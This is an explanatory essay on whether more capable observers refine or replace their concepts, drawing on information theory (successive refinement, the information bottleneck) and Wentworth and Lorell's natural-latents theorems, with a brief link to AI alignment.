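# Do More Capable Observers Refine or Replace Existing Abstractions?

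## What it means to refine or replace an abstraction

As people, scientific communities and computer systems get better at observing and predicting, the concepts they use to describe the world change. Some old concepts survive. Engineers still calculate with Newton's mechanics, which relativity closely reproduces at low speeds. Others are abandoned. Chemists no longer explain fire by phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things give off. Philosophers of science have long disputed which outcome is typical, and AI safety researchers ask the same question about machines that may come to know more than people do. Psychologists have studied both outcomes in children and trained experts.

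### Abstractions as many-to-one maps

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature holds roughly 25 billion trillion molecules, and a complete description would list the position and velocity of every one. The temperature is a single number proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion through space, so anyone with the complete list could compute it. But nobody could recover the list from the temperature, because an enormous number of detailed states share each temperature. For example, swapping the velocities of two molecules of equal mass, or reversing every velocity at once, leaves the temperature unchanged. Mathematicians call the rule that assigns a temperature to each state a many-to-one map, because it gives many states the same temperature.

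*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) treats a large-scale description of a system as a partition of the set of all its detailed states, meaning a division into blocks that do not overlap. The description ignores all differences between states in the same block. Any variable produces a partition by grouping together the states for which it has the same value. One partition refines another when each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other. For instance, temperature rounded down to a tenth of a degree refines temperature rounded down to a whole degree. The coarse variable is then a function of the fine one, so anyone who knows the finer value can work out the coarser value.

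On this definition, an abstraction consists of the distinctions it draws, regardless of the words used for them. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume yields the same partition as measuring temperature and entropy. Two physicists who each use a different one of these pairs therefore share an abstraction, though their vocabularies differ. In contrast, describing a fluid by its local densities gives a much finer partition than describing it by its overall averages. Some pairs of descriptions are incomparable, because each draws distinctions that the other does not draw.

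### Capability, and what can happen to an old concept

An observer may be a person, a research community or a machine. Its capability is how much it can measure, store and compute, and so how well it predicts. A microscope lets an observer measure more, an archive lets it store more and a faster computer lets it compute more, and it can gain one of these abilities without the others. An observer's world model is whatever it uses internally to predict the world, such as a physicist's equations or the numbers inside a neural network. Its ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world.

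In Shalizi and Moore's account of how capability grows, observers begin with variables that interest them and that they can measure. If the record of those variables contains patterns that their present values cannot explain, the observers posit further variables and try to build instruments to detect them, dividing the detailed states more finely with the new variables. The process ends when the present state of the description captures everything in its history that helps predict its future. Every starting set of variables has a unique coarsest refinement with this property.

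In that account, every gain in capability refines the old description, because the observer only adds distinctions. Real observers have limited memory, so they also drop distinctions. Many of their concepts are latent variables, which are quantities that people posit to explain their observations but can't observe directly. A different quantity can replace a posited one if it explains the same observations better. Whether the old concept is then lost depends on what the observer has kept.

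Palessandro's smallest example is a system of two switches, each on or off, which gives four detailed states. An observer at first records only the left switch. If the observer learns to read the right switch as well and records both, the new description refines the old one. If the observer records only the right switch instead, the old information is lost, because the position of one switch does not determine the position of the other.

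Refinement means that old concepts stay available, exactly or as approximations in their old domain, while the observer adds finer ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), gave an example in the discussion under his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). When people saw through a microscope that wood consists of cells, they kept the concept of a tree and learned something about trees, rather than concluding that the things in the forest were "cell-trees" and that there had never been any trees.

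An observer replaces an abstraction when it adopts new concepts from which nobody can recover the old ones, even approximately. For example, a traveller might plan journeys by an almanac of lucky and unlucky days, then switch to weather forecasts. The forecasts predict bad journeys better, but nobody could calculate from wind, rain and air pressure which days the almanac marked as unlucky.

In coexistence, one observer keeps both old and new concepts and uses each in different circumstances. Whales are an example. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, the host Daniel Filan raised them as a case of people correcting a wrong concept, since older texts class whales as fish and biologists class them as mammals. Wentworth did not accept that the older grouping was simply a mistake. He replied that grouping whales with mammals is far more useful for questions about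 genes and metabolism, but that it is still better to think of a fish when considering the shape of a whale's body. Neither grouping can be computed from the other, as descent puts the whale nearer to the cow than to the tuna and body shape does the reverse.

An observer who keeps both the old and new groupings has a finer overall description than an observer with only one of them, so coexistence is a kind of refinement under the strict definition in terms of partitions. It deserves its own name because the observer could not recover the old grouping from the new one.

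### Recoverable and represented

An old concept is recoverable if its value can be computed, within a stated error, from the new concepts. It is represented if the new world model itself uses it as a variable. Every represented concept is recoverable, because its value can be read directly from the model, but a recoverable concept need not be represented, as a simulated gas illustrates.

A program that simulates a gas stores a position and a velocity for each atom. At each small time step, it calculates the forces on the atoms and updates their velocities and positions. The stored numbers completely determine the temperature. In LAMMPS, a program for simulating molecules, a separate command calculates it. The manual page *compute temp command* gives the formula T = 2E / (n k), where E is the total kinetic energy of the atoms, n is the number of independent ways in which they can move, and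 k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts energy into degrees. LAMMPS sets up this calculation by default when it starts, but the motion of the atoms need not depend on the result. *Running Simulations*, a guide to a similar program called OpenMM, describes a method that keeps the total energy constant and can run without ever computing a temperature. It also describes a method that holds the gas near a temperature chosen by the user, 300 kelvin in the example, and uses that number to calculate the motion. The temperature can be calculated from the stored numbers in both simulations, but only the constant-temperature simulation uses a temperature to move the atoms.

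Defining "recoverable" also requires a measure of error. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a paper on translating between the concepts of two agents, uses conditional entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the old concept's value once one knows the new variables. Zero bits means the old concept is exactly a function of the new variables, and a fraction of a bit means a guess from them will usually be right.

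A small error does not guarantee that the calculation is easy. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally, with what looks like noise in between. Only someone with the key could recover every concept from that noise. Conversely, people's difficulty in understanding a concept is weak evidence that the calculation is hard. A commenter under Wentworth's 2021 post described how traditional Polynesian navigators track the apparent movement of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the method, and the navigators struggled with bird's-eye charts. Yet someone with a chart, a clock and a table of star positions could calculate the bearing of the reference island at any moment.

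An observer may still need a concept it has replaced if its world contains people who hold that concept. A historian who no longer relies on the almanac, for example, may need to know which days it listed as unlucky to predict when its readers stayed at home. The historian can then recover the concept as a fact about the readers, even though it is no longer part of the explanation of the weather. For concepts such as justice, this may be the most important way to recover them, because they plausibly depend on human instincts and history as well as on the things people apply them to.

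### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In a 2021 post, Wentworth conjectures that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth calls this conjecture the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is also that these compact summaries are the objects and concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same ones.

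Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that compact summaries of this kind exist for most physical systems. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries. He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and hopes that theorems will settle much of convergence.

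The gas is again the clearest case. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. An observer whose measurements are even slightly wrong soon loses all useful information about the gas except its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container. This follows from the physics of the gas, they say, so it holds for a superintelligence or an alien as much as for a human. However, the argument concerns predictions made after some time has passed, and it does not apply to an observer with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power. It also gives no comparable derivation for trees or friendship. And it bears more on what information a capable observer must keep than on the form in which the observer keeps it, a gap that Wentworth and Lorell list among their open problems.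 On form, they argue only informally that a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to carry the smallest sufficient summary.

One reader of the 2021 post proposed separating a "useful" abstraction hypothesis from a "unique" one, a distinction that affects whether observers refine or replace their abstractions. If each part of the world has one best set of summaries, an observer that already uses that set has no reason to abandon it as it grows more capable, and will mostly refine it. If several sets work equally well, an observer can switch between them without predicting any worse, and the old set may not be recoverable.

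Alignment researchers ask the question because people state their goals in human concepts. A person who wants an AI system to protect forests or avoid causing pain could not restate that wish in terms of quantum fields. The essay *Convergence of abstractions* argues that a system needs sufficiently precise versions of these concepts to act on human values, and that engineers who want to understand a trained system must translate its internal workings into concepts they themselves use. If a concept is represented, engineers might locate it inside the system and direct the system's planning towards it. If it is merely recoverable, they must first find the calculation that extracts it. If more capable systems replace it, an instruction that uses it may no longer refer to anything in the system's world model, though researchers disagree about whether this is likely.

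### Kinds of evidence

Mathematicians can prove that an old description must be recoverable from any new one that meets certain conditions, and can construct cases where the old description cannot be recovered. These theorems cover observers of unlimited capability, which no experiment can reach, but researchers still have to check whether real observers and concepts meet the conditions. Physicists test recoverability for particular pairs of theories by deriving one from the other, often quantifying the error. Such a derivation does not show that a mind or machine using the newer theory would also represent the older concepts.

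The best examples of replacement come from history, because historians can follow a concept from its adoption to its abandonment and ask what its users lost. However, historians and philosophers choose which cases to study, and striking cases may be rare. Counting how many terms and theories have lasted addresses this problem, but it requires deciding when a term whose meaning has changed is still the same term.

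Psychologists can test the same person before and after learning, or put an expert under time pressure and see whether an older idea interferes with the answer. Their experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence of coexistence, but they cover only modest gains in capability within a single species. Researchers who study neural networks can deliberately vary capability by changing a network's size or training data, and can look inside for variables that correspond to human concepts. Their evidence is most relevant to representation. But many of the networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so a human concept inside one may have come from those people rather than from the structure of the world.

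## Information theory: when the best coarse description can be kept and extended

An observer that has made the best summary its capacity allows may later have the capacity for a longer one. Information theorists have asked when it can extend the old summary without loss, and how much it loses by extending it when starting over would be better.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose an observer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into k cells and must report a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, but can only name the cell that contains the number. A listener then guesses the midpoint of that cell. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the guess and the true number. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) proves that the cells that minimize this error have equal width, which gives an error of 1/(12k²). The best two cells meet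 at 1/2 and have an error of 1/48, or about 0.0208. The best three meet at 1/3 and 2/3 and have an error of 1/108, or about 0.0093. The best four have an error of 1/192, or about 0.0052.

The best four cells subdivide the best two, so an observer that moves from two cells to four refines its description. The best three cells do not, because the middle one contains the cut at 1/2. If the observer keeps that cut, the best use of a third cell is to split one of the halves down the middle. The error is then 5/384, or about 0.0130, 41% more than the error of the best three cells. The observer could avoid this by cutting at 1/3 from the start, since the best three cells preserve that cut, but its two-cell description would then have an error of 1/36, a third more than the minimum.

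An observer that switches to the best three cells keeps much of the old distinction. Two times in three the number falls in an outer cell, which settles whether it is above or below 1/2. In the middle cell, the two halves are equally likely. The conditional entropy of the old description given the new one is therefore 1/3 bit, out of the one bit the old description held. For any odd number k of equal cells it is 1/k bit, so someone who knows which of 101 cells holds the number can nearly always tell which half it is in. A very fine description nearly determines a simple coarse one whether or not the cells nest. In this example, the observer loses the most information about the old distinction when its capability grows only a little.

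When data points are grouped by similarity, the best groupings into different numbers of clusters also generally do not form a hierarchy. *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arutyunova and Röglin, 2022) calculates how much worse the groupings can get when they have to form one. If groupings are judged by their largest cluster radius, some hierarchy always stays within a factor of 4 of the best grouping at every level, and no smaller factor works for all data sets. If they are judged by their largest cluster diameter, the factor is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. These are worst cases, and ordinary data may have hierarchies much closer to the best groupings.

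### Successive refinement

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, concerns the same trade-off between length and accuracy for long streams of data. The rate is the number of bits used per data point, and the distortion is the average error, by whatever measure the user chooses. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average error can be kept to D. It equals the smallest possible mutual information between the data X and the reconstruction X̂, among all reconstructions whose average error is at most D. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the average uncertainty about another. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data with variance σ², and with squared error as the measure, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit per data point cuts the error to a quarter.

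Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked when an observer can reach two points on this curve in turn. The observer first uses R(D₁) bits per data point to bring the error down to D₁, then adds R(D₂) − R(D₁) bits to reach a smaller error D₂. In total, it uses no more bits than if it had aimed for D₂ from the start. Their example is an image sent first in outline and then in increasing detail. If this is possible for every pair of error levels, they call the problem successively refinable.

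Equitz and Cover's theorem is that an observer can refine from D₁ to D₂ without loss exactly when there are optimal descriptions X̂₁ and X̂₂ for the two levels that form a Markov chain X → X̂₂ → X̂₁. Once someone knows the fine description X̂₂, the data add nothing to what they know about the coarse description X̂₁, so they could generate X̂₁ without looking at the data again. The Soviet information theorist V. Koshelev had already argued that the condition is sufficient, and Equitz and Cover proved that it is also necessary. Codes that refine without loss have a tree structure, in which the coarse description picks a branch and the additional bits pick a leaf on that branch.

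They showed that three kinds of problem always satisfy the condition. The first is Gaussian data with squared error. The second is any source with finitely many symbols, if the error is the probability of naming the wrong symbol. The third is data from a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, if the error is the absolute distance. In the Gaussian case, the fine description is the coarse one plus a correction. Suppose the coarse description of a block takes 20 bits and the correction another 20. Finding them in two steps takes about two million comparisons, whereas searching directly for the best 40-bit description takes about a trillion. An observer with limited computing power therefore has a reason to build on the description it already has, even though both methods use 40 bits. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*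 (2026) applies the same property to compressing language models, so that the first part of a longer code serves as a coarser version of the model.

The condition does not always hold. In Equitz and Cover's counterexample, the data consist of the symbols 1, 2 and 3, and the error is the distance between the guess and the truth. Symbols 1 and 3 each have probability 0.45, and 2 has probability 0.10. An observer with no information should always guess 2, because that guess is never wrong by more than one. With a little information, its best description uses all three guesses. With somewhat more, the best description uses only 1 and 3, and the probability that the truth is 2 is exactly 0.10 after either guess. Any rule for converting these guesses into the old ones would leave that probability at 0.10. No such rule can therefore reproduce the old description, in which a true 2 was more likely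 after the guess 2 than after the other guesses. With still more information, the best description uses the guess 2 again.

Here a category that was useful to a poorly informed observer disappears as the observer learns more, and then returns. This happens whenever the middle symbol's probability is below 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17). Above that threshold, the best description uses all three guesses at every level of error, but refinement still fails between some levels until the probability reaches √2 − 1 (about 0.41). From there on it always succeeds. The Gaussian result is also not robust to small changes in the data. Chow and Berger (1997), in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*, showed that refinement fails for an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same spread and different centres.

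These theorems all concern long blocks of data that the observer describes jointly, whereas the opening example concerned one number at a time. The difference matters even for Gaussian data. If an observer describes a single Gaussian number, the best two cells meet at the average and the best four subdivide them. But the best eight do not subdivide the best four, because the outer cuts of the four move from about 0.98 to about 1.05 standard deviations from the average. With one bit, the single-number description has an error of 0.363 of the variance, compared with a limit of 0.25 for long blocks. A person who sorts objects one by one into a few categories is probably closer to the single-number case, and a program that compresses a large archive is closer to the theorems.

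When refinement fails for long blocks, the loss is limited. *All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) proves that, under squared error, data from any source of independent data points can be described in two stages so that neither stage uses more than half a bit per data point above the minimum. If the first stage must be optimal, the second needs at most one bit per data point above the minimum. Neither bound depends on the source or on the two error levels. *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes* (Feng and Effros, 2003) lowers the bounds to 0.3802 and 0.7250 of a bit, and extends the second to any number of stages.

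An extra half bit per data point matters little to an observer that already uses ten. At that level of accuracy, each bit cuts the squared error to roughly a quarter, so half a bit changes the error by about a factor of two. The same guarantee is much weaker for an observer that uses only one bit per data point, as it would if it described each one by a yes-or-no concept. The bound shows that keeping old descriptions never requires many extra bits, but it allows a large proportional increase when descriptions are crudest.

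### Summaries for a purpose

Rate-distortion theory requires someone to choose a measure of error in advance. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, in which the observer instead chooses a target Y to predict. The observer sees a source X and stores a representation T computed from X alone. Among all representations whose mutual information with the source, I(X;T), is at most some capacity λ, the best has the greatest mutual information with the target, I(Y;T). As λ grows, the best representations trace a curve of relevance, I(Y;T), against the information kept about the source, I(X;T).

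*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) gives the example of a living cell. The source is the changing concentration of nutrients around the cell, the representation is the level of certain molecules inside it, and the target might be the future concentration, for which the cell must prepare. If all the variables are Gaussian, the best representation grows in steps as capacity increases. At low capacity it is a single noisy number. Above a threshold, it becomes worthwhile to add a second number that captures another feature of the signal, and at higher capacity perhaps a third.

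In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) asked whether an observer whose capacity rises from λ₁ to λ₂ can build its new best representation on the old one. They define successive refinement as adding a supplement S₂ to a best representation T₁ at the lower capacity so that the pair T₂ = (T₁, S₂) is a best representation at the higher capacity. The pair's complexity is that of T₁ plus whatever S₂ adds, and its relevance adds up the same way, so S₂ must add enough relevance within the extra capacity to reach the maximum possible at λ₂. As in Equitz and Cover's theorem, this is equivalent to a Markov chain in which T₁ can be generated from T₂ without going back to the source.

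Charvin and colleagues established refinement for three families of problems. In the Gaussian case, compressing an already compressed representation yields one that is still optimal for the original source, which is a stronger property than refinement. In the second family, the source completely determines the target, as when every photograph in a collection has one correct label. An optimal representation then gives the label some of the time and a blank otherwise, and an observer with more capacity fills in more of the blanks. The researchers admit that this solution is not very interesting, since it is only a noisy copy of the target, and they do not know whether better-structured solutions exist or can be refined. For the third family, in which the source and target each have only two possible values, they proved refinement between any two capacities.

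For other problems with finitely many values they devised a geometric test. Each value t of a representation leaves the observer with a probability for each possible value of X. If X has three values, these beliefs can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. A representation with several values gives several points. Their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, is the set of beliefs that can be reached by mixing them. If refinement holds, there are best representations for which the hull of the coarse points lies inside the hull of the fine points. The converse also holds under a mild technical condition, which was met in all of their experiments. A computer can check the test quickly. The test also explains the three-symbol counterexample. The fine description has two points, both of which give the middle symbol a probability of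 0.10, so its hull is a line segment along which that probability never changes. The coarse points lie off the line and therefore outside the fine hull.

Charvin and colleagues then generated random problems in which source and target each had three values, and computed the best representations at every capacity. At zero capacity the beliefs form a single point. As capacity rises, this point splits into two, which move apart, and later into three. In most examples refinement failed while there were only two points, because they moved along curves and the straight segment between their later positions missed the earlier ones. After the split into three, the hull became a triangle, which usually grew to contain the earlier positions, almost at once in some examples and only at much higher capacities in others. The loss tended to peak just before the split and fall sharply just after it. If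 this pattern holds generally, an observer's old distinctions are most at risk shortly before it gains a new category.

They measured the loss as the information about the source that T₁ holds and T₂ lacks, under the most favourable way of relating the two representations, divided by the total information the two hold together. In the six problems they illustrate, the largest loss at any pair of capacities ranged from 0.31% to 2.03%. In all the problems they examined, including some with twenty source values and ten target values, the loss never exceeded 5.4% and did not grow with the size of the problem.

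These are small problems without the structure of real data, and the paper does not claim that the figures carry over to richer ones. A loss of 2% of everything stored could also be a much larger share of a coarse representation that held little. The measurements cover only two stages, because no algorithm is known to be reliable for more, so they do not show whether small losses add up over many improvements.

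Charvin and colleagues use a theorem of David Blackwell to show that refinement holds exactly when the fine representation is at least as good as the coarse one for every decision that depends on the source, including decisions unrelated to the target. They imagine an animal whose senses evolved to judge whether things are edible. If refinement holds, a better sense for edibility is also at least as good as the old one for finding mates or avoiding predators. If it fails, the animal would have done better at some task with the old sense.

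The loss disappears again for an observer with enough capacity. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves that an observer whose representation retains everything in the source relevant to the target can use it to compute a best summary for any lower capacity, without returning to the source. On the way to that capacity, an optimal observer with a fixed target may give up some old distinctions, though typically few in the problems that Charvin and colleagues tried. Once it can store everything relevant to that target, it can recover all of its earlier best summaries. The theorem does not imply that the observer would still represent or use those summaries, because the theory measures how many bits the observer stores, not how it arranges them.

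### When the data or the goal change

These results describe an observer that gains storage while everything else stays the same. Charvin and colleagues note that their source and target are fixed throughout. So their comparison with school courses, in which advanced students sometimes have to unlearn what beginners were taught, covers only lessons that were simplified to fit limited storage.

Better instruments or new experience can change the source itself. In the opening example, suppose the observer learns to detect larger numbers and finds that the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 3. If it can now name four cells instead of two, the best cuts are at 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. The old cut at 1/2 is gone, although the observer can both see and store more than before. Keeping that cut and adding two others would be less accurate, because the old cut suited a range that turned out to be only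 part of the whole.

A change of goal can do more damage. In *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017) allowed each stage to have its own target and found that refinement is still sometimes possible without loss. If the source is a fair coin toss and the targets are different noisy copies of it, the same kind of summary is best for all of them, and an observer can pass from one to another without loss. But refinement fails completely when the source has two independent parts and the first target is one part and the second target is the other. The most compact summary for each target then contains nothing about the other, so an observer that switches targets and remains optimal throughout keeps no information about its old target. To keep the old summary as well, it needs as many bits as the two summaries combined.

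## Theorems on translating concepts between two models of the world

Successive refinement concerns a single observer who lengthens its summary. Other theorems give conditions under which one observer can compute another's concepts, even if their models have nothing in common except their predictions. If one observer uses an old theory and the other uses a successor based on more information, these conditions guarantee that the old theory's concepts can be recovered from the new one.

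These theorems address a difficulty popularized by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions yet posit entirely different things behind what we observe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice treats a list of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. They would offer roughly the same odds on any bet about the numbers, yet Bob's network may have no part that corresponds to the bias of Alice's die. Accurate prediction alone therefore cannot guarantee that a concept carries over from one model to another.

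People nevertheless understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a baby learns a new word from a few examples, so it must already have singled out most of the things a word might refer to. Their 2025 theorems give conditions that would guarantee a match between people's concepts.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two places or two times. For every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, the two models give the same probability, though they may differ on the rest of the world. Each model contains a latent variable, which may be one quantity or several. Alice wants to know whether she could compute her latent variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

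A latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. For example, if a die has an unknown bias, early rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about later rolls from the early ones. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latent variables to mediate, because people normally posit a latent variable to explain why observations are correlated.

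A latent variable is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. For example, someone can name the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from either of two different small patches of it. A natural latent is redundant and also mediates between X₁ and X₂. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any two well-separated regions give the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region does not help predict the other.

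The central theorem is that every mediating variable determines every redundant one. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given any particular value of Bob's variable. The value Alice computes from X₁ is then independent of the value she computes from X₂. But the two values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's variable therefore goes with just one value of Alice's.

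Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent variable, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use all of X₂. If Alice can recover her variable from any model Bob might have, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is redundant. Natural latents are therefore the only mediating variables guaranteed to translate.

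The theorem requires only that the old concept be readable from each of two separate parts of the world, but it requires the new model to account for everything those parts have in common. A model of the weather can omit an almanac's lucky days, but any model that fully explains why two copies of the almanac match must determine which days it lists as lucky. Some things people care about, such as whether a friend is secretly unhappy, may not be readable from two separate parts of the world, or even from one.

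### A case with three bits

Let A, B and C be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). A is a natural latent, because each observation contains it and B is independent of C. Suppose Alice's latent variable is (A, B) and Bob's is A. Both variables mediate between X₁ and X₂, and both models make the same predictions. Alice can recover A from Bob's variable, but it gives her no information about B.

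Bob's model can omit B because B affects only X₁ and so does not contribute to the connection between X₁ and X₂. The model could not omit B if Alice and Bob also observed X₃ = (B, D), where D is another coin toss. X₁ and X₃ would then have B in common, and any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₃ determines B.

Even for A, the theorem guarantees only that it can be recovered from Bob's model, which need not represent it. Bob could toss a coin K and store two bits, K and whether A matches K. Together the bits determine A, but neither alone gives any information about it. An observer who stores the whole of X₁ also satisfies the mediation condition, and in that case the theorem guarantees only that Alice can compute her concept from the raw data. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents anyway, partly because a system that has to reason reliably without depending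 on any single input will tend to track redundant variables. This argument is informal and not part of the theorem.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

The theorem also covers imperfect mediation and redundancy. The mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given the mediating variable. The redundancy error of each observation is the conditional entropy of the redundant variable given that observation. The conditional entropy of the redundant variable given the mediating one is at most the sum of these three errors.

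In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since someone who has seen only one batch is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the two medians often differ.

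If we count an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A batch determines its own median exactly, so a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.04. Before the first toss, someone who doesn't know the bias has a full bit of uncertainty. An observer who moves from "this coin favours heads" to "this coin lands heads 62% of the time" therefore keeps the old concept almost intact. The reverse translation fails because the median does not mediate between the batches, so someone who knows only that heads came up more often can still learn about one batch from the other.

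### When the two observers predict differently

An observer that becomes more capable usually predicts better than before, so its old and new models disagree. The error allowance does not cover this disagreement, because Alice and Bob must still assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they need not agree on anything else.

Wentworth and Lorell had already found in 2024 that they could not simply relax this requirement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two strings, X₁ and X₂, of a million random bits each. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit string, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain. Under its owner's probabilities, each latent meets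 the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits, measured as the average evidence that one observation of both strings would provide for the correct model over the other. Models whose predictions are close by this measure can therefore have latents that differ by a million bits.

Fifty bits is small beside a million, but it corresponds to odds of a quadrillion to one, and a single look at the data would settle the dispute. In *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the problem the main remaining loophole, but reply that the agents could in principle resolve their differences by experiment, because they disagree about predictions. One reader of the 2024 post doubted that the result was a flaw, arguing that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment on the brain should change how neuroscientists divide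 the brain into parts. If so, the example counts against any general guarantee of refinement, because learning something decisive is one way for an observer to become more capable.

Some partial results cover observers that disagree. The 2024 post considers one kind of natural latent, constructed by redrawing each observation at random from its distribution given all the others. In the million-bit example, Alice's and Bob's latents of this kind differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later added a general bound on the mismatch between two such latents, which they describe as mediocre because it worsens in proportion to the number of observations. Another version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, avoids this problem but requires both agents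 to explain the same recorded data.

The central theorem does not require Alice and Bob to agree fully, since its proof uses only Bob's probabilities. If Bob also expects the two readings of Alice's concept to match, his mediating variable determines her concept, however much better he predicts everything else. A physicist with a detailed model of a gas can predict fluctuations that an engineer with a thermometer cannot, but both expect thermometers at opposite ends of the container to agree. If the physicist's model explains that agreement, temperature can be recovered from it. In the million-bit example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether the two readings match. The theorem no longer guarantees that an old concept can be recovered when better predictions show that its supposedly matching readings do not match, as when doctors find that two tests for one disease often contradict each other.

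Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that connects them, the old theory's natural latents over those parts can be recovered from the new one. They mention the relation between Newtonian gravity and general relativity as an example of the kind of survival they want to explain, but do not identify the observations and latent variables that would make the theorem apply. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proved a correspondence theorem with a similar aim, for theories that made successful predictions before scientists abandoned them.

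### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if each of the two observations determines some shared quantity, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates this condition to two older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner measure is the most information about the observations that a variable can carry if each observation determines it. The Wyner measure is the least that a variable can carry if knowing it makes the observations independent. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. They differ for typical distributions, and for every pair of Gaussian quantities whose correlation is neither zero nor perfect. So Gaussian data, which always allow successive refinement, almost never have an exact natural latent.

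Even slight noise makes the two measures differ. Suppose that X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is an exact report of it. The result of the toss is a natural latent, and both measures equal one bit. If the report is wrong 1% of the time, nothing about either observation can be inferred with certainty from the other. The Gács–Körner measure drops to zero, while the Wyner measure is still about 0.99 bits. For this reason *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a randomly chosen distribution has probability zero of containing one.

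The approximate theorem still works well in the noisy case. Someone who sees only the report has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the toss, so any mediating variable determines the toss to within 0.08 bits. How common natural latents are therefore depends on how much error one accepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect useful approximate ones in gases, in repeated rolls of a die and in systems where one quantity persists long after everything else is scrambled. They rely on intuition for these examples and do not calculate the errors.

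### Condensation

A natural latent captures only what a set of observations has in common. Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, covers a whole system of concepts, some broad and some narrow. The essay *Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list, and the clerks keep notebooks with tags that show which questions each notebook helps to answer. For each guest, a clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag for any of the guest's questions, and the aim is to keep the total length of those notebooks small. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it helps to put differential equations in a separate notebook with both tags. A guest who asks about both subjects then gets that material only once.

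To answer a set of questions, a guest must read at least as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls a system perfect if it achieves this minimum for every possible set. In the three-bit example, the questions are X₁ and X₂. With one notebook for each answer, a guest who asks both questions reads four bits, although the answers together contain only three. With a notebook for A that has both tags, and notebooks for B and C that have one tag each, the guest reads two bits for either question and three for both, so this system is perfect.

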